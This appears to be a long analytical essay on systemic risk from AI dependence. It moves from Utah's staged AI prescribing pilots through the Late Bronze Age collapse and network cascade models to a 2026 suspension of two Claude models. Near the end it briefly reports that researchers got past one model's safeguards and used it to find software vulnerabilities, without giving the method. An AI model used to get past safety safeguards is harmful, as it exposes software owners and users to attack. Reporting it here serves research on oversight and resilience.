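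*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The objection is sound, and speed is not the main point of disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues either, whose scenario is gradual by design. Societies took decades to adopt electricity and now can't do without it. Time helps only if institutions use it, and Roman emperors had centuries to settle a rule for the succession but never did.

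The main point of disagreement is whether the institutions that would correct AI's effects stay independent of AI and of the companies that sell it. A regulator with its own experts and sources of evidence could learn during a slow transition, but one that relied on those companies for its analysis might approve each step without being able to judge it.

Adoption could also speed up. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would remove much of the delay of building a separate product for each job, though organisations would still have to decide how much authority to give it.

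### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has been testing how a government might hand over authority to AI in stages. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. Later, physicians check only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

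The state's own account, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, describes stricter review at the start and looser review later. Review begins with approval by two independent physicians, then moves to weekly reviews, and then to monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. To move beyond full review, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped it. A severe injury to a patient pauses automatic prescribing and brings back full physician review.

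The system can choose only from approved skin treatments, and it must turn away minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. Nolla's agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. These rules limit how serious a mistake can be and leave someone responsible for it, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existing institutions can manage AI.

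Checking a sample of decisions catches fewer mistakes than reviewing them all. Suppose an AI system issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them were wrong. A random check of 10% would include one of the errors on average, and about a third of the time it would include none. Complaints from patients and pharmacists would reveal some of the rest. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but clinicians and the system can agree because they made the same mistake.

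An earlier Utah pilot shows how well the checks worked when experts objected. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board was taken by surprise in January 2026, when Doctronic's system for renewing prescriptions launched. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and it described the board's role as advisory (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

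The board could not stop the pilot, but the state changed how it ran such tests. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before the system can leave the first phase. The office does not say whether the board's objections led to these changes.

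The pilots also show how quickly a government can widen what it delegates. In April, the state reassured the board that Doctronic's system could not start new prescriptions. Six months later, it let Nolla's system start prescriptions for acne. Each decision had its own safeguards and covered a narrow task, so neither put the health system at risk. But the rules require evidence only that an AI system performs well enough to receive more authority, not that the state could take that authority back from many such systems at once. The state could easily return 500 patients to full physician review, but for 500,000 it would need thousands of hours of physicians' time at short notice, and clinics that had come to rely on AI might no longer employ enough physicians to provide it.

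## Trade links and spreading failure in the Late Bronze Age

Several states in the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a few decades around 1200 BC, even though they had separate treasuries, armies and rulers. Some archaeologists explain this as a cascade, in which the failure of one state causes the failure of others that rely on it. If they are right, this is the main ancient example of failure spreading between independent states. Rome's loss of Africa, by contrast, hurt its other provinces because they shared a treasury. The Bronze Age evidence is much thinner than the Roman evidence, because few written records survive and many dates are uncertain by decades.

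### The eastern Mediterranean around 1300 BC

Two empires dominated the region. Egypt controlled the southern Levant (modern Israel, the Palestinian territories and western Jordan). The Hittites ruled northern Syria and much of Anatolia (modern Turkey) from their capital, Hattusa. Assyria and Babylonia lay to the east, and Mycenaean kings governed parts of Greece from fortified palaces. Cyprus exported copper, and the merchants of Ugarit, on the Syrian coast, connected the sea routes with inland caravans.

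Many of these states had palace economies, in which officials collected much of what people produced and shared it out according to the ruler's plans. Kings also exchanged goods with one another. Fourteenth-century letters from Amarna in Egypt mention gold, tons of copper and the dowries of princesses, all of which the kings treated as gifts between equals. Merchants who travelled with the royal messengers probably traded ordinary goods in far larger amounts.

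Bronze made long-distance trade hard to avoid because it is mostly copper with about a tenth tin, and tin deposits are rare. A ship that sank off Uluburun in southern Turkey in about 1320 BC was carrying 11 tonnes of copper and tin ingots, probably to a Mycenaean palace, according to Juniata College's *Metal Ingots From Ancient Shipwreck Reveal Path of Prehistoric Globalization*. Science News' *Complex supply chains may have appeared more than 3,000 years ago* reports that one tonne of this was tin. The two metals were therefore in roughly the right proportion for bronze, with enough to make about 11,000 swords weighing a kilogram each.

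Powell, Frachetti and colleagues (2022) used the chemistry of tin ingots from the Uluburun shipwreck to trace the tin to its mines (*Tin from Uluburun shipwreck shows small-scale commodity exchange fueled continental tin supply*). About two-thirds came from the Taurus Mountains in Turkey (The Past, *Isotope analysis reveals origins of Uluburun shipwreck cargo*). The rest came from Central Asia, more than 3,000 km away, where small communities of highland herders produced it (WashU, *Findings from 3,000-year-old Uluburun shipwreck reveal complex trade network*).

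The cargo shows how far the network reached, but not how much buyers depended on it. A buyer with both sources could have lost the Central Asian one and still had most of their tin. The ship also sank more than a century before the collapse, so the supply may have changed in between.

### What happened, place by place

ACOUP dates the main wave of destruction to about 1220–1170 BC, and warns that archaeologists can often tell that a building burned but not why. The most careful survey is archaeologist Jesse Millek's *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies* (2023), which re-examines the excavation reports for each site. The table combines his findings with the usual dates.

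| Place | Date (BC) | What excavators found | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattusa | About 1200 | An emptied city, where some monumental buildings burned later | The Hittite Empire ended |
| Mycenae and Tiryns | About 1200–1190 | Several burned buildings, with weapons in houses at Tiryns | Some people stayed, but palace rule ended |
| Ugarit | About 1185 | Fire in all but one area, and dozens of weapons in streets and open spaces | The city stood empty for centuries |
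| Pylos, in south-western Greece | About 1180 | A burned palace with weapons scattered through it | Palace rule ended |
| Troy | About 1180 | Fire across the whole site, weapons and several dead | People soon rebuilt |
| Maa-Palaeokastro, on Cyprus | About 1200 | Fire across the whole site and scattered weapons | People rebuilt, then left peacefully |

Older accounts describe a much wider disaster. In 1993 the historian Robert Drews argued that almost every significant city in the eastern Mediterranean was violently destroyed within forty or fifty years. Millek checked 153 destructions that scholars had placed around 1200 BC and rejected 94 of them, or 61%. In 26 cases, writers had cited a destruction that the excavation reports did not support. Drews, for example, dated an eighteenth-century BC destruction in central Turkey to about 1200 BC. In another 35 cases, scholars had assumed a destruction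 on slight evidence, such as ash on a floor or burned material in a pit.

The other 33 had the wrong date, and many of these were real disasters. Lachish and Azekah, in the southern Levant, burned in about 1130 BC. Millek accepts only destructions from roughly 1225 to 1175, but anyone who thinks the collapse lasted a century could reasonably include some of the later ones. He rejects 61 of the 153, or 40%, for reasons other than date.

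Most of the 59 destructions he accepts were limited. Only eight affected a whole site, and 19 affected a single building. His site-by-site list gives these likely causes:

| Likely cause | Number of destructions |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 36 |
| Warfare (including one case that may have been arson) | 10 |
| Arson or ritual burning | 6 |
| Natural causes other than a clear earthquake | 3 |
| Accident | 2 |
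| Earthquake | 2 |

These findings are strong evidence against a wave of burning cities. They are weaker evidence about whether states collapsed, since a government can disappear without a fire, as the Hittite court did when it left Hattusa. Strict standards can also miss violence. Cumonow (2025) reassessed 48 sites in the southern Levant by looking for at least three signs of violence, and presumed there had been no violence where the evidence was inconclusive. An army that captured a town without burning it might leave too few signs to meet that standard.

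### How good the evidence is for each stress

A drought in central Anatolia has the firmest date. Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023), in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, measured the growth rings of juniper timbers from ancient structures at Gordion, about 230 km west of Hattusa. Narrow rings usually mean dry years. The team looked for years whose rings were among the narrowest 6.25%, because about that share of years at the nearest modern weather station has been too dry for a normal cereal harvest.

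Between 1270 and 1135 BC, such dry years occurred consecutively only once, from 1198 to 1196, give or take three years. At least half of the years from 1198 to 1187 were also among the driest fifth. Carbon isotopes in the wood support this, since their proportions change when a tree closes its leaf pores to save water.

Farmers in the region could usually store enough food to get through one bad harvest. Three in a row would have emptied the stores, and caravans could not bring enough grain overland to feed the Hittite heartland. Nine texts mention famine or grain shortages in Hittite lands. Only two date from the very end of the thirteenth century BC. The others are probably earlier, so the Hittites had experienced shortages before the worst drought began.

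The tree rings also show three equally dry years from 1494 to 1492 BC, which the Hittite kingdom survived. As with the Minoan earthquakes, the shock alone therefore can't fully explain the collapse. The later drought came during a longer dry period, which may have made it worse. Manning and colleagues also suggest that the Hittites had taken on more risk by clearing land and specialising in herding. They conclude that the drought contributed to the collapse but was not the only cause, and accept that they can't establish direct causation.

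Evidence for drought elsewhere is less precise. In *Crisis in Context*, Knapp and Manning (2016) reviewed records from lake mud, caves and the seabed and found reasonable signs of a drier climate, but could date the change only to within about a century. They were especially critical of a team led by David Kaniewski, which had linked drought to an attack on Tell Tweini, near Ugarit, and dated the attack to 1194–1190 BC. Their reanalysis of the radiocarbon dates gave a most likely range of 1182–1111 BC, entirely later than the team's dates.

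Millek doubts that Tell Tweini was destroyed, because people abandoned most of its buildings, which show no sign of burning. The online article *Bronze Age Collapse* also describes a study of ancient plant remains from Syria, in which Karakaya and Riehl found no clear evidence of widespread famine. Drought in central Anatolia therefore doesn't show what conditions were like across the whole region.

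Letters from Ugarit record hunger there. One official warned the king that his household would starve, and the king himself asked the pharaoh for grain. These are good evidence of a shortage, although people asking for help have a reason to exaggerate. The letters don't show whether drought, war or lost trade caused the shortage.

Attacks are well documented at a few places. The weapons in Ugarit's streets are hard to explain without a battle, and Michigan Public (2014) quotes a letter saying, "Our city is sacked." Egyptian inscriptions describe battles with groups historians now call the Sea Peoples, first under the pharaoh Merneptah in about 1207 BC and then under Ramesses III in 1188 or 1177 BC, depending on how scholars reconstruct the order of Egyptian reigns.

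Ramesses III lists the Hittites among the peoples the invaders destroyed before reaching Egypt. Excavations at Hattusa make this doubtful, because the court had already left when the buildings burned. A pharaoh also had reason to exaggerate the strength of an enemy he had defeated. At most sites with signs of fighting, nobody knows who the attackers were.

The evidence for earthquakes as a cause of the collapse has weakened. Amos Nur and the archaeologist Eric Cline had proposed an "earthquake storm", a series of earthquakes over about fifty years. Millek attributes only two of his 59 destructions to earthquakes, one on Cyprus and one in Jordan. He accepts that earthquakes struck Beth-Shean and Tell Deir Alla, both in the Jordan Valley, but dates them to around 1150 BC, too late to have started the collapse.

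Internal revolt has the least direct support. At Emar in Syria, fire destroyed the monumental buildings but left the houses next to them untouched, which would fit either a revolt against the rulers or an attack by an outside enemy who wanted to remove the local government. At Gla in Greece, people seem to have emptied the fortress before someone burned its gates and main building, so that fire looks planned. Hazor, another supposed case of revolt, burned in about 1250 BC, a generation or more before most of the other destructions.

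### From a perfect storm to synchronous failure

Cline made the best-known case for a systems collapse in *1177 B.C.* (2014). According to Michigan Public, he argued that climate change, famine and migration combined in a "perfect storm", but that the deepest cause may have been the structure of these societies. They may have been "hypercoherent", meaning so dependent on one another that even a small disturbance could spread and grow.

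This idea draws on earlier work by Colin Renfrew, the archaeologist who described peer polities. The Human Journey's *The Perfect Storm* quotes his 1979 account, in which "the failure of a minor element started a chain reaction" that eventually brought down the whole structure. In normal times, the same connections would have helped a city with a poor harvest get grain from its trading partners.

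In 2022 Cline and Luke Kemp restated the argument using a framework called synchronous failure. As Arnscheidt and colleagues explain, Thomas Homer-Dixon and his co-authors had developed it in 2015 to describe modern crises. They argued that more human activity, closer connections and less diversity make three interacting processes more likely.

A "long fuse, big bang" is a slow build-up of pressure that ends in sudden change. For the Bronze Age, Kemp and Cline point to growing inequality and reliance on trade over many decades. Letters and cargoes show extensive contact between states, but not how much any population's survival depended on it.

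"Simultaneous stresses" are troubles that affect a society at about the same time, such as drought, migration and earthquakes. "Simultaneous" is used loosely, because the stresses Kemp and Cline list lasted from a few days to several decades. A three-year drought and an attack ten years later could still have combined if the drought had used up food or money the defenders needed.

In a "ramifying cascade", one failure spreads into others. Kemp and Cline describe several such loops. Scarce food led cities to fight over what remained. Failed cities produced refugees and unemployed soldiers, some of whom became pirates and attacked the trade routes. Lost trade and poor harvests reduced government revenue, which left rulers less able to stop the next attack. The Western Roman Empire lost revenue in a similar way, but in the Late Bronze Age the loss would have spread between states as well as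 within them.

Kemp and Cline think the phrase "perfect storm" is misleading if it suggests that unrelated shocks happened to coincide, because in their account the shocks made one another worse. They also accept that, without a reliable sequence of dates, nobody can tell whether the loss of one critical city destabilised the rest.

### Which links scholars have documented

The separate troubles have much better support than the connections between them. The table sets out the main steps in the argument.

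| Proposed step | Direct evidence | What scholars have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Drought reduced Hittite harvests | Tree rings, and texts about grain shortages | How much food was lost |
| Poor harvests cut taxes and made soldiers desert | Little or none | The whole step |
| Coastal states withheld grain from the Hittites | Hints in texts | How much harm it did |
| Drought made the Sea Peoples migrate | Egyptian records of their attacks | Their reasons for moving |
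| Attackers destroyed Ugarit | Weapons in the streets, and letters about enemies | Who they were |
| Ugarit's fall helped to bring down other cities | Little or none | The whole step |

In Cyprus Mail's *Tree study shows how drought may have doomed ancient Hittite empire* (2023), the anthropologist Brita Lorentzen, one of Manning's co-authors, says crop failure "would have led to" lost taxes, mass desertion from the army and migration. Her account of how a farming state might fail is reasonable, but she is inferring the probable effects of famine, not reporting events that Hittite scribes recorded.

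The most important claim in a cascade explanation is that one city's fall led to another's, and this claim has the weakest support. To test it, archaeologists would need to know the order in which the cities fell. Knapp and Manning note that the changes took place over nearly a century and a half, across an area of about 6 million km². They describe the precise dates in Cline's book as best guesses.

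Unrelated events can also look like a chain reaction when they happen close together. If ten cities fell independently, at random dates between 1220 and 1170 BC, the average gap between one fall and the next would still be less than five years. The same drought could also have caused several cities to fall close together. Tainter thinks the Mycenaean palaces collapsed because they had exhausted themselves by competing. Some specialists also emphasise strains inside the Mycenaean states, including conflict among the elite and the burden of large building projects.

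Other researchers have used network models to show that losing certain pairs of centres together could have set off a cascade, if the assumed connections are right. *Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025) still presents it as a hypothesis that the network amplified the threats and spread each society's problems to the others. Cline co-wrote the paper, so this fairly reflects the state of the theory.

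### How much people depended on the palaces

Failures that spread through trade could ruin a population only if people needed the traded goods. Kemp and Cline say their analysis deals mainly with cities and elites because evidence about the larger rural population is so poor. A palace that lost its tin might have struggled to equip soldiers or reward followers, while a village that grew its own barley could have carried on for much longer.

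The Hittite heartland is a difficult case for the theory that too much interdependence caused the collapse. According to Manning and colleagues, its people went hungry partly because they couldn't import enough grain. Caravans suited light, valuable goods, and most of the heartland lay too far from the sea for ships to help. Better connections might have saved lives there. The state may have been vulnerable in a different way, because the court, army and tax system all relied on the same harvests.

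The tin trade also did not rely on palaces at every stage. The herders who supplied part of the Uluburun cargo lived far beyond the control of any Mediterranean king. After the collapse, long-distance exchange shrank and broke into smaller networks, but it did not stop. This suggests merchants and small communities could keep some trade going without royal officials.

But the collapse affected country people too. In the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, up to 90% of small settlements may have emptied. The villagers might have relied on the palaces for protection or stored food, or they might have fled the same drought and fighting that harmed the palaces. Either way, the losses are too large for the collapse to have been only a change of government.

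### Why some societies survived

*Resilience and Rebirth* (Cline 2024), an excerpt from the book *After 1177 B.C.*, compares eight of the region's societies and concludes that each took its own path. The Hittite and Mycenaean political systems ended, and in Greece even writing disappeared. But part of the Hittite system survived in northern Syria, where a branch of the royal family ruled from Carchemish. The city shows no sign of destruction around 1200 BC, and it already had its own rulers and administration, so it could function after the capital was gone.

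Egypt survived as a smaller power. Ramesses III defeated the invaders, but his wars strained the treasury. Millek notes in *Destruction and the Fall of Egyptian Hegemony over the Southern Levant* that Egypt had taken labour, taxes and local resources from the southern Levant, and that its rule there may have lasted in some form until the reign of Ramesses VI, which ended in 1137 BC. If so, Egypt withdrew gradually, decades after the fall of Ugarit. Egyptian officials in the Levant had responded to the dry climate by breeding hardier cattle and growing more grain. Egypt still lost its empire abroad, but it kept its kings, writing and much of its administration, though rival rulers later divided the country.

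Cline counts the Assyrians and Babylonians as resilient, although Assyria lost much of its power for almost two centuries. When it recovered in the ninth century BC, the Assyrian state adapted successfully by relying more on conquest for supplies it had previously obtained through trade, with disastrous results for its neighbours.

Cyprus and the Phoenician cities, on the coast of what is now Lebanon, did better. Cline says they transformed themselves. Some Cypriot towns emptied, but the people of Kition rebuilt extensively, and there is no sign of a violent break there. The Phoenicians expanded into trade that Ugarit had handled and later built a network across the Mediterranean.

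These outcomes are hard to explain if close trade connections were enough to cause a collapse. Cyprus and the Phoenician cities depended on trade, so they should have been among the worst affected. Ugarit, also a trading port, fell completely. One important difference is that attackers burned Ugarit, while Millek finds no reliable evidence of destruction around 1200 BC at Byblos, Sidon or Tyre. A surviving trading city could even benefit from a competitor's fall.

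This comparison supports a narrower claim than Cline's original account of hypercoherence. Connections could bring raiders and shortages, but also grain and new business. It probably mattered more whether a society could replace a connection that failed, and whether it still had a working government when that happened.

Cline similarly recommends having second and even third systems for trade, food, banking and administration, and being self-sufficient enough to survive losing trading partners. He admits that others would probably recommend the same without studying the Bronze Age. He also suspects that modern society will collapse sooner or later, but this is a personal judgement that eight ancient cases can't support.

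Backup systems also require resources. A king who stored three years of grain would have needed more land, storehouses and guards, and for most of his reign the extra grain would have seemed wasted. The Hittites had built large grain stores, but preparing for a drought that came once or twice in a century would have taken food from farmers who already had to survive the ordinary dry years.

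## How failure spreads when many services share the same AI

Archaeologists can't tell whether the fall of one Bronze Age city brought down the next or whether the same drought weakened several at once. A society that depends on AI could also fail through a cascade or from a shared cause. In a common-mode failure, unrelated services stop at the same time because they share a component, such as an AI model.

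### The fragile world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that civilisation could be in danger even if the urn holds no black ball. Useful technologies build on one another, so more and more things have to keep working. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

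His main example is farming. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals. A farmer who lost a horse could borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that analyse its data. If the servers fail, the farmer may not know how much to water the corn, or may be unable to run the irrigation. The neighbours can't help, because they use the same servers.

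This is a different danger from Tainter's. In his theory, societies exhaust their reserves by paying for complexity. Manheim's societies may be getting richer, but they cut back on spare parts and backups because efficiency pays. He says that his hypothesis fails if any one of three assumptions is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
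2. Economic growth never produces such abundance that people can easily afford backups for everything.
3. Some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure.

He adds that fragility ends in collapse only if people have lost the simpler alternatives. Failures must also be rare enough that people build far more than they can maintain or replace before one occurs. And the failures must either spread from system to system or share a cause.

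The condition about rare failures implies that a moderate investment in reliability can make things worse. Frequent small breakdowns reveal a weakness while it is still easy to fix, and the investment may prevent those breakdowns without removing the weakness. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a long record of reliable service could mean either that a system is safe or that a large failure is building up. And because the hypothesis includes the word "indefinitely", no period without a collapse would be long enough to count against it.

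Manheim is more convincing on why firms invest too little in resilience. Suppose a supplier is worth $10 million and its failure would cost other companies $100 million. Its owners can lose only the $10 million, so they will spend too little on preventing the failure. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about banks, which consider the harm their failure would do to their immediate creditors but not to the rest of the network.

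### When a system needs every part

Manheim gives a simple formula for a system that stops if any of its parts fails. If Fᵢ is the chance that part i fails in a given period, and the parts fail independently, then:

Chance that the system fails = 1 − Π(1 − Fᵢ)

The symbol Π means that the terms in brackets are multiplied together, which gives the chance that every part works. With three parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, like the three inputs of the old farm, the system fails about 3% of the time. With 50 equally reliable parts, it fails about 39.5% of the time.

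Backups greatly reduce the risk. If each of the 50 parts has a second copy that also fails 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both copies of a part is 0.01%, and the whole system fails only about 0.5% of the time. Having many parts is therefore much less dangerous than having parts with no substitutes. But the improvement shrinks if both copies can fail for the same reason.

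Suppose a hospital's booking system and a bank's fraud checks each fail 1% of the time, independently. Both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. The hospital and bank then rebuild their systems around the same AI model, which fails 0.5% of the time. Because both systems fail whenever the model does, they are now down together at least 0.5% of the time, or nearly 44 hours a year, fifty times as long as before.

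If the model is the only thing that can fail, each service is down half as often as before. The hospital and the bank would each see their own record improve, but neither could see the joint risk from its own record. With 100 services, the average number down at any time falls from 1 to 0.5, but all 100 are down at once for 44 hours a year.

A cascading failure has to travel along links, so a company can protect itself with a stock of supplies or a second supplier. A common-mode failure doesn't travel along links, so it can't be interrupted this way. Manheim points out that extra copies of a program usually don't help, since they all contain the same bug. Programmers make this worse through a practice that is normally good: they try to replace several pieces of code that do the same job with one shared piece. The shared piece is easier to maintain, but if it fails, it fails everywhere it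 is used.

Shared components can also be hard to see. The 2011 tsunami disaster in Japan shut down a factory that made a pigment for metallic paint. Carmakers had bought the paint from several suppliers to protect themselves, but they then discovered that all of these suppliers got the pigment from that factory. Even companies with no supplier in common can share a flaw if they use the same method. Spectre, a security weakness in computer processors, affected chips from different makers because they all saved time by guessing what a program would do next.

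### How cascades behave in theory

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) studies two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a set of power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer, and each computer on one station. To keep working, a station or computer must also be connected to the main body of its own network.

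Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that relied on them stop. These losses cut other computers off from the main body of their network, so they stop too. The power stations that depended on these computers then fail, which breaks up the power network further. This continues until nothing more fails, and either a connected core survives in both networks or both fall apart.

A single random network can hold together if its members have more than 1 link each on average. Buldyrev and colleagues found that two interdependent networks need about 2.46. The difference is easier to appreciate in networks whose members average four links:

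| | Single network | Two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members whose random loss destroys the core | 75% | About 39% |
| Share still working just before that point | Close to zero | About 31% |

The single network shrinks gradually as the damage increases, so its operators can see trouble coming. In the paired networks, almost a third of the members are still working when a little more damage destroys the core of both. Hubs, the few members with very many links, protect a single network against random failures. They are less useful in a pair because a hub may depend on a poorly connected member of the other network.

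In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) asked whether dense connections make banks safer. In their model, banks lend to each other but must first meet other obligations, such as deposits, wages and taxes. If a bank's investments do badly, it may have to sell them early at a loss. If it still can't pay, its creditors lose money and may default too.

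Whether spreading loans across many banks makes them safer depends on the size of the shock. Suppose a failing bank can't repay 60 units, and ten other banks each have a reserve of 10. If the ten lent equal amounts, each loses 6 and survives. If one of them made the whole loan, it fails. But if the loss is 200, equal lending costs each bank 20 and all ten fail. If only two of them made the loans, those two fail, their depositors bear the rest of the loss, and the other eight survive. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England called such networks "robust-yet-fragile" in 2009, and Acemoglu and colleagues' results confirm his conjecture.

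### Why real systems differ from the models

Italy's 2003 blackout inspired Buldyrev and colleagues' model, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017). Power grid breakdowns disrupted communications and transport, and *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes how these disruptions then sped up the grid's failure. The blackout therefore supports the mechanism but cannot confirm the threshold of 2.46.

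That number depends on strict assumptions. *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (2010) notes that a real power station usually supplies several communication stations, and that a communication station usually controls several power stations. A station that can run on either of two sources of support may survive losing one, just as a hospital with its own generator can keep working when it is cut off from the grid. The model also places links at random, whereas engineers choose where to put them, and it does not include repairs.

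The banking results don't transfer directly either. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of this research, stresses that the results vary with the model and the type of contract between institutions. A bad debt can be divided among creditors, so each loses less when there are more of them. But when a supplier's AI model becomes unavailable, each customer loses the whole service, however many customers there are.

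Banks' experience is more relevant once those customers look for another supplier. Imagine five equal AI suppliers, each with 30% spare capacity. If one fails, the other four can each handle the 25% increase in work. If two fail, the remaining three each face 67% more work, so they slow down or turn customers away. Customers' ability to switch therefore limits the damage from a small failure but spreads a large one to the remaining suppliers. Suppliers have to pay for spare capacity, and a chip shortage would make it harder to maintain.

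### What is known about shared AI

There is little evidence on how many essential services share an AI model. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes in passing that a few leading models and datasets dominate the field, but gives no market shares. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned in November 2024 that reliance on a small number of AI suppliers could increase risk across the financial system, and that firms using similar models might make the same trades at the same time.

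Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision processes. They offer this as a reason to investigate, not as a measurement of the correlation.

A shared model could also cause harm without an outage. Suppose a bank uses one AI system to assess loans and another to check the assessments, and each misses 5% of bad loans. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of bad loans get past both. If both systems run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 5%, in which case the second check would add nothing. This would be harder to notice than an outage, because both systems would appear to be working.

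The best-documented common-mode failures of recent years come from software and networks that AI services also use. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and some airlines took days to recover. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted online services for about 15 hours. The following month, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects much of the web's traffic, interrupted ChatGPT and Claude. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six.

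The Cloudflare failure is the most relevant to AI. A user who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT had two models from two companies, but both relied on Cloudflare. Recovery was fast because one central repair restored service for everyone. CrowdStrike's customers waited much longer because the damage was on their own machines. A model that runs in a supplier's data centre is therefore a single point of failure, but it may also be quick to restore.

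### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either one.

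Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

Customers had little time to prepare. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), who ran a script that called Fable 5 repeatedly, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after government approval on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

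Anthropic's other models kept running throughout. The Next Web reported that people who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and called this a significant downgrade for coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 had scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 69.2%.

The effect on people's work seems to have been much smaller. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment and found that better test scores did not translate into more work. It examined pull requests (proposed code changes) from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool records by default which model wrote each change. Any rival explanation for a change in output would have had to affect only Fable 5 users, begin on 12 June and end on 1 July.

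This is good evidence that programmers could manage with the older models, although pull requests are an imperfect measure of work because they vary in size and difficulty. Business spending also suggests this. *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026) uses data on 70,000 businesses to show that in August, more than a month after Fable 5 returned, it accounted for only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than Opus 4.8. Many of the businesses thought it too expensive.

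People who defend computer systems had more reason to object. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model. Their letter appeared within three days, too early to show how much the ban had harmed anyone's defences. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as those in Amazon's report, which suggests that users of Fable 5 lost little in this respect. But Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so its partners had no equal substitute.

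The withdrawal was a mild test of dependence because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around it. An earlier case has a similar limitation. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The research found no significant overall change in the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and less experienced programmers even did better. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, and the research covered a short period.

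A severe test would remove a model that organisations had used for years, along with its closest substitutes. The June order shows how that might happen without a technical fault. It disabled two products at once because they shared an underlying model, so a partner that kept Fable 5 as a backup for Mythos 5 would have lost both, even with access through several cloud companies. A broader order could cover every advanced model from one country, and foreign users would need an alternative made or hosted elsewhere.

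### How far AI could offset the risk

The ability to switch between models is the strongest reason to expect that most AI failures will stay small. Many models accept ordinary written instructions, so a customer can often replace one with another far more easily than a factory can replace a specialised machine. Suppliers can also build switching into their products. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 handle any request that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Switching is harder for an organisation that has tested and approved only one model for a sensitive task, or has adjusted its procedures to that model's behaviour.

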